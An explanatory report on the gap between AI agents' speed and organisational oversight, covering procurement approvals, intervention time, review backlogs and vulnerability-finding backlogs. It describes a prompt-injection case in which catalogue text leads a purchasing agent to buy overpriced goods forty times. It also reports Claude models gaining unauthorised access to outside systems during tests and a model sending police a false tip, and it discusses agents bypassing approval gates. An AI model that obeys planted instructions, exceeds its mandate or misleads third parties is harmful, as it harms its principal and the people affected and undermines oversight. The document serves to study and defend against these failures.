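# AI agents that act faster than organisations can decide: search, bargaining, routing, and the means of oversight

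## What AI agents do for organisations, and how organisations decide

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies and public bodies use agents to find suppliers, negotiate terms, direct work and respond to events, often within seconds or minutes. These organisations make their own decisions through reviews, approvals and meetings that take hours to months. A governance gap exists when agents' actions take effect faster, or in greater numbers, than the people responsible can check, stop or correct them.

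*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized manufacturer whose purchasing agent reorders consumables when stock runs low, up to 50,000 Indian rupees per order. The agent compares vendors' quotes and chooses on price and delivery without asking anyone. One morning a vendor's catalogue page includes text saying that a rival's quotes should be treated as unavailable. The agent follows this text as an instruction and buys from the only vendor left at 20 per cent above the market price. It does so forty times before the monthly review, always within the limit. If every order were for the full 50,000 rupees, the firm would have spent 2 million rupees and overpaid by about 333,000. A person approving each order would probably have asked about the missing rival before the fortieth, but the firm would have waited longer for its supplies. APQC's *Cycle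 time in days to issue a purchase order* reports a median of 2.0 days from purchase request to purchase order across 1,250 companies.

### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes a system an agent. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. A language model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions in other systems (a database query, a click, an email) and turns the results back into input for the model. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools and sometimes a memory. Because the outcome of each step feeds into the next plan, the agent can drop an approach that fails and try another.

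In a worked example from *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a procurement agent receives a purchase request and extracts the requester, amount, urgency and category. It can search approved catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes and draft the order, and it issues the order only after the firm's policy checks pass. In one variant, the agent retrieves an outdated vendor record and completes its task by sending a valid-looking order to a supplier outside the approved list, which breaks the firm's rule.

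Access to an ordering system lets an agent place an order but does not give it the authority to do so. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, grants that authority through a mandate, which states limits on what the agent may do, spend or agree to. The counterparty, the other party to the transaction, may be a person, an organisation or its agent. Some agents can create other agents, and Reid and colleagues would generally give each new agent only a subset of its parent's permissions.

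In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the goals that designers give an AI agent to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance the right choice in every circumstance. Some of the agent's choices will therefore rest on something other than its principal's wishes. The manufacturer, for example, had capped each order but not the number of orders.

Firms are still working out how much authority to grant AI agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms and close deals at scale. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found more caution in mid-2026. Most agents at these firms worked internally, where staff or automated tests could check their output, and outward-facing agents had narrow jobs such as extracting information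 from documents. Both accounts may be right, since a trade outlet's examples probably lean towards the firms that have granted agents the most authority.

### How organisations decide

Organisational deliberation means the reviews, consultations, approvals and meetings by which an organisation reaches a decision it will stand behind. It depends on dividing authority between levels. A company's board keeps the largest decisions and delegates the rest, usually with a spending limit for each level of management, and a request above someone's limit goes up a level. The equivalent for agents is escalation, which means passing a decision to a person or body with more authority. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that prepares a $45,000 order to a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 threshold, so the system suspends it and messages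 the supply chain manager, who reviews and approves it before it goes out.

In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, the ordering agent compares suppliers' prices, lead times and reliability, then drafts a purchase order. It passes the draft to a person for approval and, at the same time, to another agent for transmission. Unless that second agent waits for the approval, the person is only notified of the order and has no control over whether it is sent.

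The manager's signature on the $45,000 order is a useful check because the manager did not propose the order. Separation of duties is the rule that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. Suppose the proposer gets one order in twenty wrong, and an independent reviewer misses one error in ten. Then only one order in 200 goes out wrong. The rule also means that a fraud needs two people instead of one. Both benefits depend on the reviewer being independent. Reid and colleagues list separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend to agents without reinventing them, but they also warn that agents built from one specification share its flaws. A second copy of the manufacturer's purchasing agent, reading the same catalogue page, would quite likely have approved all forty orders.

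Committees handle decisions for which no one person has enough knowledge or standing. Most US boards have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits directors, found that the average board in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent of management. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the board's audit committee examines them. Spencer Stuart also found that 59 per cent of audit committee chairs in the S&P 500 have a background in finance or public accounting.

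The delay gives the organisation time to gather information. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, explains that the government needs time to evaluate proposals and negotiate if it is to spend taxpayers' money wisely, and that it has to balance this against quick delivery. Delay also lets a second reader catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The people a decision will affect get a chance to object, which makes them more likely to go along with it afterwards. Somebody also signs the decision, so a named person is responsible for the result.

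*Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan 2025) gives the example of an agent that sources a component for a car maker. The agent has to know what the rest of the company is trying to do. Some of that knowledge is held by workers who may have reason to hide how much the new component would raise their output. The choice will also affect careers, so people inside the firm will try to influence it. Consulting them brings out both real objections and lobbying, and an agent that skips consultation misses the objections along with the lobbying.

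Some slow decision-making has no benefit. World Commerce & Contracting (2021), a trade association, counted at least seven functional owners with competing goals over the life of the average contract, and complained that failures are always blamed on someone else. A firm can wait weeks for all seven and still have nobody accountable for the result. In a survey by the compliance assessor Schellman, cited in *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), 42 per cent of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer, but that person often could not halt a deployment when a risk emerged.

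### Typical durations

The figures for agents and for organisations were measured in very different ways, so they can be used to compare orders of magnitude and little more. *MyAG* (2026) includes timings of a web agent's actions in the browser. The Decoder, a news site, reported data from the AI developer Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026) covers five agents that read, check and enter customers' orders at Unilever, a consumer-goods company. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) studies agents that operate ordinary desktop software. For organisations, Federal News Network gives the median from the audit office's study of US defence contracts above $250,000, and the *2025 Contracting Benchmark Report* (2025) from Ironclad, which sells contract software, draws on the company's own customers.

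| Step | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent scrolls a page, or clicks once | 1.00 second, or 3.66 seconds (means) | *MyAG* |
| Coding agent works without human intervention | about 45 seconds (median) | The Decoder |
| Five agents read, check and enter a customer's order | about 90 seconds | PYMNTS |
| Agent completes a 50-step computer task (2025) | over 40 minutes (one task) | *OSWorld-Human* |
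| Purchase request to purchase order | 2.0 days (median) | APQC |
| Defence contract, solicitation to award (2022) | 32 days (median) | Federal News Network |
| Commercial contract, creation to signing | 42 days (mean) | Ironclad |
| Interval between board meetings | about 7 weeks (7.1 meetings a year) | Spencer Stuart |

A question for the board that comes up at a random moment waits three and a half weeks on average for the next meeting, unless the chair calls a special one. Waiting times also vary with contract value. The defence median fell from 41 days in 2019, but GAO found that over roughly the same period the median for contracts and orders above $50 million rose by 70 days. Lawyers take part in 76 per cent of the contracts in Ironclad's data.

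Agents are not always quick. In the 2025 desktop task, most of the delay came from planning and reflection, which are calls to the language model. That result is old for this field and probably overstates the time a current agent would need. Agents can also work unattended for longer than before. In The Decoder's figures, the median stretch of unattended work stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A person can fall behind an agent because it acts fast or because it works unattended for a long time.

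AI agents mostly shorten handling time. About 2 million of Unilever's roughly 20 million annual orders arrive as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and photographs of paper forms. At the previous 15 to 20 minutes each, those orders would take 500,000 to 670,000 hours a year; at 90 seconds each, they take 50,000. That saves a lot of clerical time, but it need not shorten a decision by much. If a purchase takes two days from request to order, including 20 minutes of a buyer's work, cutting those 20 minutes to 90 seconds shortens the whole process by less than one per cent, because nearly all the rest is waiting and approval.

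Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found a related effect in simulations on NK landscapes, a mathematical model of search in which the value of each choice depends on other choices. Compulsory authorisation slowed the most capable searchers disproportionately when the delay was long compared with the time they lost on fruitless search. For example, an agent that finds a supplier in an hour and then waits two days for approval takes 49 times as long as it would without the wait, while the same wait makes a human buyer who needs two weeks take 14 per cent longer. Whether people see this as a reason to shorten approvals or to keep them will depend on whether they want or fear the agent's speed.

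### Transaction costs, routing and reaction

Many of the costs that agents reduce are what economists call transaction costs. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase's 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm*, which *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises. Coase asked why firms exist if markets are efficient, and answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find sellers (search), agree terms with one of them (bargaining), and make sure both sides keep to the terms (enforcement). A firm does the work itself when these costs exceed the cost of organising it internally, so the firm's boundary lies where the two are equal at the margin.

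Bryan notes that AI agents can, in principle, search, negotiate and measure much faster than people. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who hesitates to change her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again. Her assistant agent could explain them to the new preparer's service agent with almost no effort on her part. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that some economists call the extreme case a "Coasean Singularity", in which transaction costs fall dramatically and agents reach highly tailored agreements.

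The disagreement is over whether agents reduce the costs that hold transactions back. Another work titled *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds latency, model error, gaps in audit and the burden of human override to the list of costs, and agents could increase several of these. Bryan asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and whether the signer should be liable. He expects the benefits of agents to trail their abilities, perhaps by many years, because firms would first have to change habits, rules and relationships that suited earlier technology. He advises firms to loosen these. For instance, a software evaluation process designed for large vendor purchases has to change once a coding agent can cheaply write a program for a single project.

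Experiments can understate the obstacles. The trials in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) deliberately leave out the approval rules, cost-verification databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off found in real procurement systems. They can show how well agents bargain, but not how long a binding deal would take, because that depends on what they leave out.

Routing means choosing where something goes next, such as which market receives an order, which road a driver takes, or which worker or agent gets a task. IT help-desk agents already do this when they classify an incoming ticket and send it to the right team. Reaction is an automated response to an event, often the output of another automated system, which may respond in turn. People have the least time to intervene in reactions. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a case recorded by the security firm CrowdStrike in which an intruder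 moved from one computer to others on the same network, known as lateral movement, in 27 seconds. Nobody can notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. Intervention time is the time between a wrong action and its effective halt. It consists of the time to detect the action, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and the possible loss grows with it.

### Three governance settings

Somebody has to be in a position to impose a remedy, and who that is depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents:

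- **Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent, sets its permissions and can change or stop any part of the system.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, which may come from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each governs its own agents and loses unilateral reach over the whole.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority. Distrust is the default, and any common standards are voluntary.

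The remedy for the manufacturer's forty orders would depend on the setting. If the fault had come from its own stock-monitoring agent, the firm could have corrected both agents the same afternoon. In a shared marketplace, the operator could suspend a vendor that plants instructions in its catalogue, while the manufacturer could complain, leave or fix its own agent. On the open web, only a court can make the vendor remove the text, so the manufacturer has to rely on checking what its agent reads and limiting what it buys. In all three settings, oversight gets harder as the number of agents grows, because they produce more actions than reviewers can meaningfully examine.

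Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a federated or open setting by choosing to deploy there, whatever its technical ability. The choice may be less deliberate than this suggests. They also report that consumers' agents have begun to use companies' customer-facing services, so a company that thinks it has built a service for people may already be dealing with agents it does not govern.

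## How the gap between action and intervention is measured

An organisation can fall behind its agents in three ways. An action may be complete before anyone can respond, as when a supplier accepts an order within two seconds and the contract binds the buyer before a manager has read the notification. Actions may arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, even if each one waits for review. Or agents' behaviour may change faster than the organisation revises its rules, in which case reviewers can process every request on the day it arrives and still approve things nobody wants.

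A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. More reviewers will shorten a queue, but they cannot recall an order that is already binding. Holding every order until someone approves it prevents orders from going out too early but creates a queue.

The slow revision of rules is the hardest of these to measure. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) calls it the pacing problem and connects it with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's course is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but expensive to change by the time the effects are plain. A single firm can measure the problem roughly by how much its agents' conduct changes between revisions of a rule. For example, the growth in Claude Code's longest unattended runs took about three months, in which the average S&P 500 board would have met about twice.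 A firm that assumed in October 2025 that its coding agents would always stop within 25 minutes would have been wrong by January.

An out-of-date rule also delays detection, because monitoring usually checks for breaches of that rule. The manufacturer's forty overpriced orders were all under the spending cap, so even an instant alarm on the cap would not have gone off.

### The cost of a slow response

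When an agent has a fault that nobody has yet halted, the expected loss is:

exposure = action rate × intervention time × share of wrong actions × loss per wrong action

Suppose an agent places 20 orders a minute, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and each wrong order costs the firm £200. The firm takes 30 minutes to detect the fault, 60 to decide what to do and 5 to carry out the decision, so the intervention time is 95 minutes. By then the agent has placed 1,900 orders, 95 of them wrong, and the firm has lost £19,000, or £200 for each minute of delay.

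| Change | Orders before the halt | Wrong orders | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 95 | £19,000 | – |
| Halve the time to detect | 1,600 | 80 | £16,000 | £3,000 |
| Halve the time to decide | 1,300 | 65 | £13,000 | £6,000 |
| Cap the agent at 2 orders a minute | 190 | 9.5 | £1,900 | £17,100 |

Halving the time to decide saves the most time here only because deciding takes longest. A faster off switch could save £1,000 at most. The cap, which is a rate limit, saves far more than either, and it works before anyone has noticed a problem. However, it also applies on days when nothing is wrong. If the firm needs 20 orders a minute, the cap holds back 8,640 orders in an eight-hour day. If those orders are lost and each would have earned £2, the cap costs £17,280 a day, slightly more than it saves in the one incident. The cap makes sense for a firm that rarely needs more than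 two orders a minute.

The formula gives an average, and the real loss can be much larger. If each order has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the number of wrong orders will usually fall between about 76 and 114. But software errors often share a cause. If a planted instruction makes every order wrong, as happened to the manufacturer, the loss over the same 95 minutes is £380,000. The formula also assumes that a wrong action does a fixed amount of harm. That is reasonable for an overpriced order but much less so for a leaked password, which may do more damage the longer it stays valid.

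Detection time also depends on the other terms. Suppose the firm checks one order in 100 at random, and the checker recognises a wrong order on sight. On average, the agent will have placed 100 wrong orders by the time the checker finds the first one, so the firm loses about £20,000 before detection. As long as the firm checks one order in 100, this expected loss is the same whatever the agent's speed or error rate (rarer errors just take longer to find). But a person checks a fixed number of orders an hour, so the share checked falls as the agent speeds up. Someone who checks 12 an hour sees one in 100 when the agent places 20 a minute, but only one in 200 when it places 40, which doubles the expected loss before detection to £40,000.

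### Backlogs

The firm could avoid most of this exposure by reviewing every order before it goes out, but a backlog would grow for as long as orders arrived faster than reviewers could check them. At 20 orders a minute and two minutes per review, the firm would need 40 people who did nothing else.

Suppose the agent sends only the most doubtful 5 per cent of its orders to review. Two reviewers can just handle the resulting 60 orders an hour. If one of them is away for an eight-hour day, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 240. When that reviewer returns, the two can only keep up with new orders, so the backlog remains until the agent slows down or someone else helps. In practice, waits become long well before arrivals reach capacity, because requests come in unevenly.

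Oversight saturation is the state in which agents produce more actions than their human reviewers can meaningfully examine. A growing backlog makes it visible, but it can go unnoticed if reviewers keep the queue short by approving orders without really reading them. A short or even empty queue is therefore weak evidence that review is working.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many transcripts a review can involve. The company had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million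 transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them.

At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours to review those 9.2 million, or about 85 years of full-time work. Only a model could have done it in weeks. The wide scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking Claude, so Reid and colleagues' warning about agents with shared flaws also applies.

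### Measured times

Few measurements exist of how long organisations take to halt their own agents, so writers on the subject use timings of computer intrusions, which security firms have collected for years. *Governing at Machine Speed* argues that people are too slow to intervene, based on the 27 seconds already mentioned and a second figure of 22 seconds. Both figures are real, but they measure different things, and neither comes from timing a company's own agent.

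The 27 seconds are the fastest breakout that CrowdStrike (2026) observed in 2025. CrowdStrike counts breakout time from an intruder's first access to the lateral movement. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes. A security analyst who is already watching can do something useful in 29 minutes and nothing in 27 seconds, so the choice of figure makes a large difference to the argument. (The firm in the example above, which needs 30 minutes just to detect a fault, would be too late in both cases.)

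*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this mainly to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the initial infection, which leaves little to hand over. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Defenders can also get faster by settling in advance some of what they would otherwise arrange after a break-in.

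Detection is much slower. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage or North Korean IT workers. The difference between 22 seconds and eight hours hardly matters next to 14 days. Some intrusions last nearly 400 days, and an organisation that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days will then have no record of how the intrusion began, which makes it hard to know what to undo. Faults in a company's own agent may be found sooner, because intruders work hard to hide and the agent usually does not.

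On 18 July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after that. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, and at most about 19 passed between the discovery and Anthropic telling the police.

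Surveys of companies give a rougher picture, and their figures change as people repeat them. *Governing at Machine Speed* reports that 82 per cent of organisations are confident in governing their agents, but that they actively monitor only 47.1 per cent of those agents. It attributes both figures to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security. Both appear to come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing the connections between programs. Claw Times, a news site, describes the 82 per cent as the share of executives in a Gravitee survey who believe their policies protect them from unauthorised agent actions. The Alliance's survey also contains an 82 per cent figure, which may explain the confusion, but it is the share of enterprises with AI agents they did not know about (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

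*Governing at Machine Speed* uses the 47.1 per cent figure in one place for the share of agents that companies monitor and in another for the share they do not. Gravitee (2026) says in its own press release that 47 per cent are *not* monitored. But a news story on the survey, reposted by longform.social, gives the mean share of agents without active monitoring and security as 53 per cent, which fits 47.1 per cent monitored. The figure is probably the monitored share, but on either reading companies monitor about half of their agents.

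The difference between 82 and 47.1 does not measure overconfidence, because the first figure is a share of executives and the second is a share of agents. The executives could all be right if the unmonitored agents can only read documents. Reported confidence also depends heavily on the question asked. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, only 47 per cent were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment. Okta, like Gravitee, sells products for this problem.

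The closest survey evidence on intervention time comes from a Cloud Security Alliance report that the security vendor Zenity commissioned. The report found that organisations often take hours or days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents. At £200 a minute, as in the earlier example, a one-day delay would cost £288,000.

### Authorisation as a brake on agents

Slow institutions also limit what agents can achieve. Suppose a purchase takes 10 days of searching and 5 days of authorisation. An agent that cuts the search to a few minutes reduces the total from 15 days to about 5. The purchase is only three times faster, even though the search is thousands of times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computing, under which speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. An even better agent would save only minutes, whereas halving the authorisation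 time would cut the total to about two and a half days.

This arithmetic applies to a single purchase. During the five-day wait on the first request, the agent can run a hundred more searches and submit a hundred more requests. The people who authorise purchases may then face a backlog they never had when searching was slow.

Luuk's finding that authorisation slows the most capable searchers most comes from a simulation with a digital and a physical version. In the digital version, an agent searches 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are real improvements and 900 are useless. It starts with 10 of the 100 already confirmed, and it can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Each test takes one unit of time, however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence is the probability, β, that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. A "regular" agent has a β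 of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one has a β of 0.9.

If a fraction r of available hypotheses is productive, an agent's chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. When r is close to zero, this is about 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the regular one. The superintelligent agent can therefore be at most nine times as fast as the regular one, however difficult the problem is. In the simulation it was 8.6 times as fast, averaging 10.5 time units against 90.3.

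Luuk then placed gates on ten hypotheses, chosen because many others depended on them, and made each gated test take 20 times as long. The gates represent measures such as multi-person sign-off and compulsory waiting periods. Over 100 runs, the superintelligent agent's average time rose almost fivefold, to 51.5 units, while the regular agent's rose by a factor of 1.6, to 146. The superintelligent agent's speed advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. In the physical version, where each test took 100 units and a gate multiplied that by five, the advantage fell less, from 8.9 times to 5.5 times.

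The digital gates took more of the regular agent's time in absolute terms (about 56 units, against 41), but the ratio between the two shrank. The size of the effect depends on Luuk's choice of a twentyfold delay, and Luuk does not offer the simulation as an empirical model of deployed AI systems. The gates only add delay and never refuse an action, so the simulation does not test whether an approver would catch a bad action, which is a large part of why organisations have approvals.

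Bryan, who expects the benefits of agents to trail their abilities, ranks five obstacles to using an agent, from easiest to hardest:

1. explaining the task to it
2. making sure that it tries to do the task
3. working out whether it can succeed once other people and agents react
4. getting it the information and help it needs from others
5. getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to permit what it does

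Only the first two are technical. The others depend on the habits, rules and relationships that Bryan thinks firms must change first.

To show how slowly such things change, he compares agents with the inventions a farmer could foresee in 1885. Electric light in the kitchen and a car to drive to market were easy to imagine and needed few other changes. The large gains in productivity came from tractors and electric water pumps, which required skilled mechanics, grain silos, bigger farms and organisations to build and finance rural grids. Thirty years later, the farmer would still have lacked many of the benefits.

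The comparison makes a lag plausible but gives little idea of its length, since an agent needs far less new equipment than a rural electricity grid. Bryan also exempts chatbots from the argument, because a worker can try one without asking the organisation to change. The Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown agents suggests that workers are trying some agents in the same way. If so, slow institutions may hold back the most valuable uses of agents, which need everyone's cooperation, while doing little to limit small, unauthorised uses.

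Delay protects an organisation only if the agent has to wait. In Luuk's simulation, the agents could not bypass a gate. Luuk acknowledges that gates fail when an agent can bypass them and act immediately, as with machine-speed financial transfers or changes to cloud systems made with login credentials. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example with physical keys or rules that require several people to authorise an action, but also expects commercial pressure to weaken such gates because they are slow.

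If the purchasing system refuses to send an order without approval, the five-day authorisation mainly harms the firm by delaying its goods. But if the agent has a password that lets it order directly, and a committee needs the same five days to decide whether to stop it, those days become part of the intervention time. The agent from the earlier example, placing 20 orders a minute day and night, would cost the firm £1.44 million in that time.

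## Search: finding faster than anyone can evaluate

A buyer who requests quotes by hand usually stops after a few. Suppose each request takes the buyer 20 minutes and each supplier needs 30 minutes to prepare a quote. Asking three suppliers then takes the buyer an hour and the suppliers an hour and a half between them. An agent can send the same request to 100 suppliers with almost no effort from the buyer. The suppliers then spend 50 hours between them quoting for an order that only one of them gets. If every buyer does this, a supplier that used to win one quote in three will win one in a hundred, and will spend 50 hours quoting for each order it wins.

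When queries take less effort to send, buyers send more of them, and the recipients have to evaluate them. The buyer also has more to evaluate, with 100 quotes to compare instead of three. The buyer's agent could compare them in seconds, but in the most detailed test so far, agents often did not compare offers at all.

### Agents that shop

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses (either Mexican restaurants or contractors), all invented. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant with crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. It searched a directory, which returned only names and descriptions, and then messaged businesses to ask about prices and amenities. Each business's agent could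 answer questions or send an order proposal. The customer's agent then paid for one of the proposals.

The score for each purchase came from a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $11 on average, a suitable meal at $10 scores $22 − $10 = $12. The same meal scores −$10 if the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores.

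When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models still beat a hypothetical shopper who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without asking about amenities.

When the text search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 (from 1,800 to 600 units, according to Microsoft). An agent could have ignored everything after the third result, so the extra results must have led to worse choices. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business on its list, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better outcomes.

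Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early. This would do damage because the agents tended to accept the first proposal. They did so in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 100 per cent in some conditions. They almost never chose the third proposal. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, it was 4.5 times (60 per cent against 13.3).

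This bias penalises any seller whose offers need internal approval. Suppose one supplier lets its agent quote the list price of £10,000 immediately. Another would sell for £9,000, but a sales manager has to approve a discount of that size, which takes until the afternoon. The buyer's agent pays £10,000 within a minute, before the manager approves the discount. The second supplier loses the sale, and the buyer pays £1,000 more than it needed to. A better product or a lower price would not have helped the second supplier, because the agent never saw its offer.

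The slower supplier could let its agent grant discounts without asking. The supplier would then win more orders but lose the manager's check that each sale covers its costs. Alternatively, the buyer could solve the problem by holding all offers until a common deadline, as public tenders do.

A buyer who takes the first of three identical offers loses nothing, so the rate at which agents accept the first offer does not by itself measure the harm. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, in fairly simple agents that did not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues think the losses from longer lists may come partly from their own design decisions.

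### Tests of newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the marketplace with 2026 models, but newer tests cover related biases. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotels, half with two options and half with three, and presented each choice in two orders. Five models, all small or weak, picked the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' attributes, but their choices differed. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

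These models saw all the hotels in a choice at once. The test therefore suggests that capable agents can compare the offers in front of them, but it did not measure whether they will wait for an offer that has not arrived yet, which a seller with an approval process depends on them to do.

Order still matters in other settings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' marketing influences shopping agents, found a strong bias towards options listed first. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where agents chose between software tools with identical listings, the tool listed first had a share of selections about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the one listed second. As with the identical offers, the user loses nothing, but a provider in a position the agent doesn't favour can lose nearly all its business.

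Training may stop agents from fixating on the first offer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compares transcripts of a selling agent before and after training. Three buyers opened with nearly equal bids, which hid how much each could pay. The untrained agent pursued the buyer who had opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never tested the buyer with the largest budget. It captured 1.5 per cent of the available surplus. The trained agent held out for its list price of $34.99 with all three buyers, saw which one raised its bid most, and captured 84.7 per cent. Two transcripts are weak evidence, but they make it less likely that this fixation is inevitable in language models.

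### The backlog of software flaws

The best-documented backlog of findings awaiting evaluation is in software security. Language models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. On CyberGym, an academic test, they found under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

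In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the position on 2 November, based on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

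| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in total | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix marked | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The ledger thus marks about 4 per cent of the remaining entries as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state on 8 September. In eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity explains that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the flaw first. Maintainers may therefore have already fixed some of the duplicates under other reports, which would make the backlog a little less bad than it looks.

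Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and counted more fixes. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12 per cent, whether or not they had replied to the report. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen's site runs its own scanner. But even by the higher count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws still had no fix.

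The backlog began at Anthropic, which by October had over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked" on human capacity to validate the findings. It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. The maintainers had agreed to this, but both measures shifted the work of evaluation from Anthropic to them.

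### An overwhelmed intake office

The experience of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, shows how much work this can be. In May, after hours of checking, the project reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to one flaw of low severity. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, later received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. About three-quarters of the 25 assessed reports were therefore false alarms.

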